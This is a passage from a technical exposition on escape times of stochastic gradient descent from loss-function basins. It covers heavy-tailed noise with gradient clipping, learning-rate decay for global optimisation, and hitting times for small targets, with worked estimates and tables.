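Once the prediction reaches order √(n/η), the curvature drops substantially and the network settles in a flatter region. If the prediction starts at order one, this happens with probability about (n/η)^(−ϑ/2), which is a power law rather than an exponential. Gess and Heydecker prove that a substantial drop in curvature without a large spike is exponentially unlikely, and they extend the results to certain ReLU networks. Escape through a large spike requires ηλ of order one, so a theory in which η tends to zero at a fixed loss cannot describe it.

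### Heavy tails: one jump replaces the climb

The action requires the log moment generating function H to be finite. In one dimension, if the probability of an error larger than z in either direction falls only like z^(−α), H is infinite for every non-zero p. SGD then escapes through a single large error. From a minimum at distance w from the edge of its basin, an error larger than w/η towards that edge is enough. Such an error has probability of order (η/w)^α, so the expected number of steps to escape is of order (w/η)^α, regardless of the height of the barrier.

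The numerical comparison uses symmetric errors with unit variance, whose sizes follow an exact power law with α = 3 above a minimum size of 1/√3. At each step, the chance of a rightward error larger than 1/η is η³/10.4. The table compares the resulting waiting time in the double well, where w = 1, with the Eyring–Kramers time for Gaussian noise.

| Step size η | Steps until one sufficient jump | Steps to climb out with Gaussian noise |
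|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,400 | 6,600 |
| 0.05 | 83,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.025 | 665,000 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Halving the step size multiplies the wait for a jump by 8, while it roughly squares the exponential factor in the time to climb.

Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, studied what happens when gradient clipping limits every update to a length b. A single jump may then be too short. Let J be the smallest number of jumps of length at most b that leads out of the basin. In one dimension this is w/b rounded up. The escape time is roughly of order

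1/η^(J(α−1)+1) steps.

The exponent comes from multiplying the probabilities of the J large jumps. A large jump has a probability of order η^α per step. SGD slides back towards the minimum within about 1/η steps, so the next large jump has to come within that window, and the probability that it does is of order η^(α−1). The first jump therefore contributes α to the exponent and each of the J − 1 further jumps contributes α − 1, which gives α + (J − 1)(α − 1) = J(α − 1) + 1.

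Clipping greatly increases the ratio of the escape time from a wide basin to that from a narrow one. For α = 3, η = 0.01 and two basins with w = 0.8 and w = 1.5, SGD without clipping stays about 6.6 times as long in the wider basin. With clipping at b = 1, SGD needs one jump to leave the narrow basin and two to leave the wide one, so the escape times are of order 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ steps. Wang and Rhee prove that as η tends to zero, SGD spends almost all its time near the minima with the largest J. Curvature at the minimum matters only through its effect on the width.

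In their simulation on a one-dimensional loss with four minima, clipped heavy-tailed SGD hardly visited the two narrow ones. Unclipped heavy-tailed SGD moved between all four, and SGD with light-tailed noise stayed trapped. They also trained neural networks with deliberately added heavy-tailed noise, which they clipped. These runs found flatter minima and did better on test data than standard SGD. The experiments support the method, but they don't show that ordinary training escapes by large jumps.

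A finite data set limits the size of the gradient error, so SGD can escape in one jump only if η times the largest possible error exceeds w. A power law can therefore describe escape over a range of step sizes, but for small enough η, escape takes many steps and the exponential law applies again.

### Decaying the step size

Practitioners usually reduce the step size during training. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, compare this with a fixed step on losses that, after a rotation of the parameters, are sums over small independent blocks. The goal is a total loss within a of the global minimum. One of their examples is

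F(x) = Σ [(xᵢ² − 1)² + 0.3xᵢ],

in which every parameter has a deep well near −1 and a shallower one near 1. The wells differ by 0.60 in loss, and the barrier out of the shallower one is 0.717.

Unit Gaussian noise adds about η/4 per parameter to the average loss, so reducing the excess to a requires a fixed step of about 4a/d. The exponent for one parameter to leave the shallower well is then 2 × 0.717/η, or about 0.36 d/a. For a = 1 and d = 100, the exponential factor is about 4 × 10¹⁵. Ozgul and colleagues prove that for some losses in this class, fixed steps of order a/d take time exponential in d. In *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons*, Shen, Herman and colleagues (2026) find the same dependence when the goal is a small distance from the minimum. Their exponent is dH/(r²ω²), where H is the barrier height, ω² the curvature and r the distance.

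With a decaying step size η, parameters can cross to the right well while the step is large, then settle more precisely as it shrinks. At equilibrium, a parameter is in the wrong well with probability about e^(−1.2/η). This probability falls to 1/d when η reaches 1.2/log d, where the crossing time is about e^(1.43/η), or d^1.2. Few parameters still have to cross after that, so the step can shrink to order a²/d without another long wait.

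The proof makes this precise by dividing the schedule into phases of constant step size. The ordinary Poincaré inequality has an exponentially bad constant because of functions that take different values in the two wells. Ozgul and colleagues use a weak version for the Langevin diffusion,

(η/2) E|∇h|² ≥ δ Var(h) − s max|h|²,

where the last term allows for differences on a set of small probability. Each phase starts close to the equilibrium of the previous one, so little probability is in the wrong place and δ determines the speed. With a step size that falls in equal decrements, SGD comes within a of the global minimum with probability at least 2/3, after a number of steps polynomial in d/a. It doesn't need to know the rotation or the blocks.

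The theorem requires each block to have a Lipschitz gradient, a unique global minimum, at least quadratic growth away from that minimum and positive curvature near it. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that SGD on a block relaxes nearly as fast as the diffusion and has a similar long-run distribution, a property the paper calls spectral transfer. The paper does not prove spectral transfer for SGD, but it does prove a polynomial bound without this assumption for a related algorithm that sets the noise level and the step length separately.

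The power in the polynomial bound can be very high. The proof's bound contains a factor that grows at least like d to the power 16(L/m − 1), where L bounds the curvature and m is the constant of quadratic growth. For the paper's test function, the Rastrigin function (a parabola with cosine ripples), L is about 41.5 and m is 2, so the power is about 316.

The simulations grew far more slowly than that. Over ten runs per setting, the median number of steps with a decaying step size was:

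| Loss | d = 100 | d = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate double wells | 3.2 million | 8.0 million |
| Rastrigin | 3,750 | 412,000 |
| Double wells with coupled neighbours | 18,750 | 52,600 |

With a fixed step size, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with dimension over the range tested. The theorem doesn't cover the coupled loss, so the result for that loss suggests that separability isn't essential. The run times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.7 million steps for the separate double wells at d = 100.

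The goal in the simulations was easier to reach than the one in the theorem. A run on the double wells stopped once every parameter was within 0.5 of its best value, however large the total loss. By the estimate above, a run with a fixed step of about 1.2/log d should also reach this goal in polynomial time. The simulated gap therefore depends on the choice of fixed steps, whereas the proved gap comes from requiring a small total loss.

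### Reaching a small target

A fixed step larger than order a/d doesn't avoid the problem. Galatolo and Chrétien (2026), in *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems*, keep the step size fixed and shrink the target, a ball B. If SGD starts from its stationary distribution μ, the time it takes to hit B becomes exponentially distributed with mean 1/μ(B) as B shrinks. They assume that the noise has a smooth density, that distant iterates are pulled back strongly, and that the stationary distribution is unique.

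The target B has to be extremely small before 1/μ(B), rather than the barrier-crossing time, determines how long runs take to reach it. In the double well at η = 0.05, an interval of radius 0.001 around the minimum at 1 has a stationary probability of about 0.0035, so 1/μ(B) is 290 steps. But half the runs start in the other well and need about 2 million steps to cross. The exponential law with mean 1/μ(B) can hold only when the radius is well below 10⁻⁷.

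In many dimensions, the parameters that meet an ordinary accuracy goal can have very small probability under the stationary distribution μ. Suppose the loss is quadratic in d parameters and the goal is a loss no larger than half its long-run average. A stationary run hits a set B within n steps with probability at most nμ(B), so the typical time to hit B is at least of order 1/μ(B). When B is the set that meets the goal, 1/μ(B) is about 140,000 steps for d = 100 and about 10¹⁸ for d = 400, although there is no barrier. If the fixed step size is only twice as large as the goal allows, reaching the goal therefore also takes exponentially long in d.
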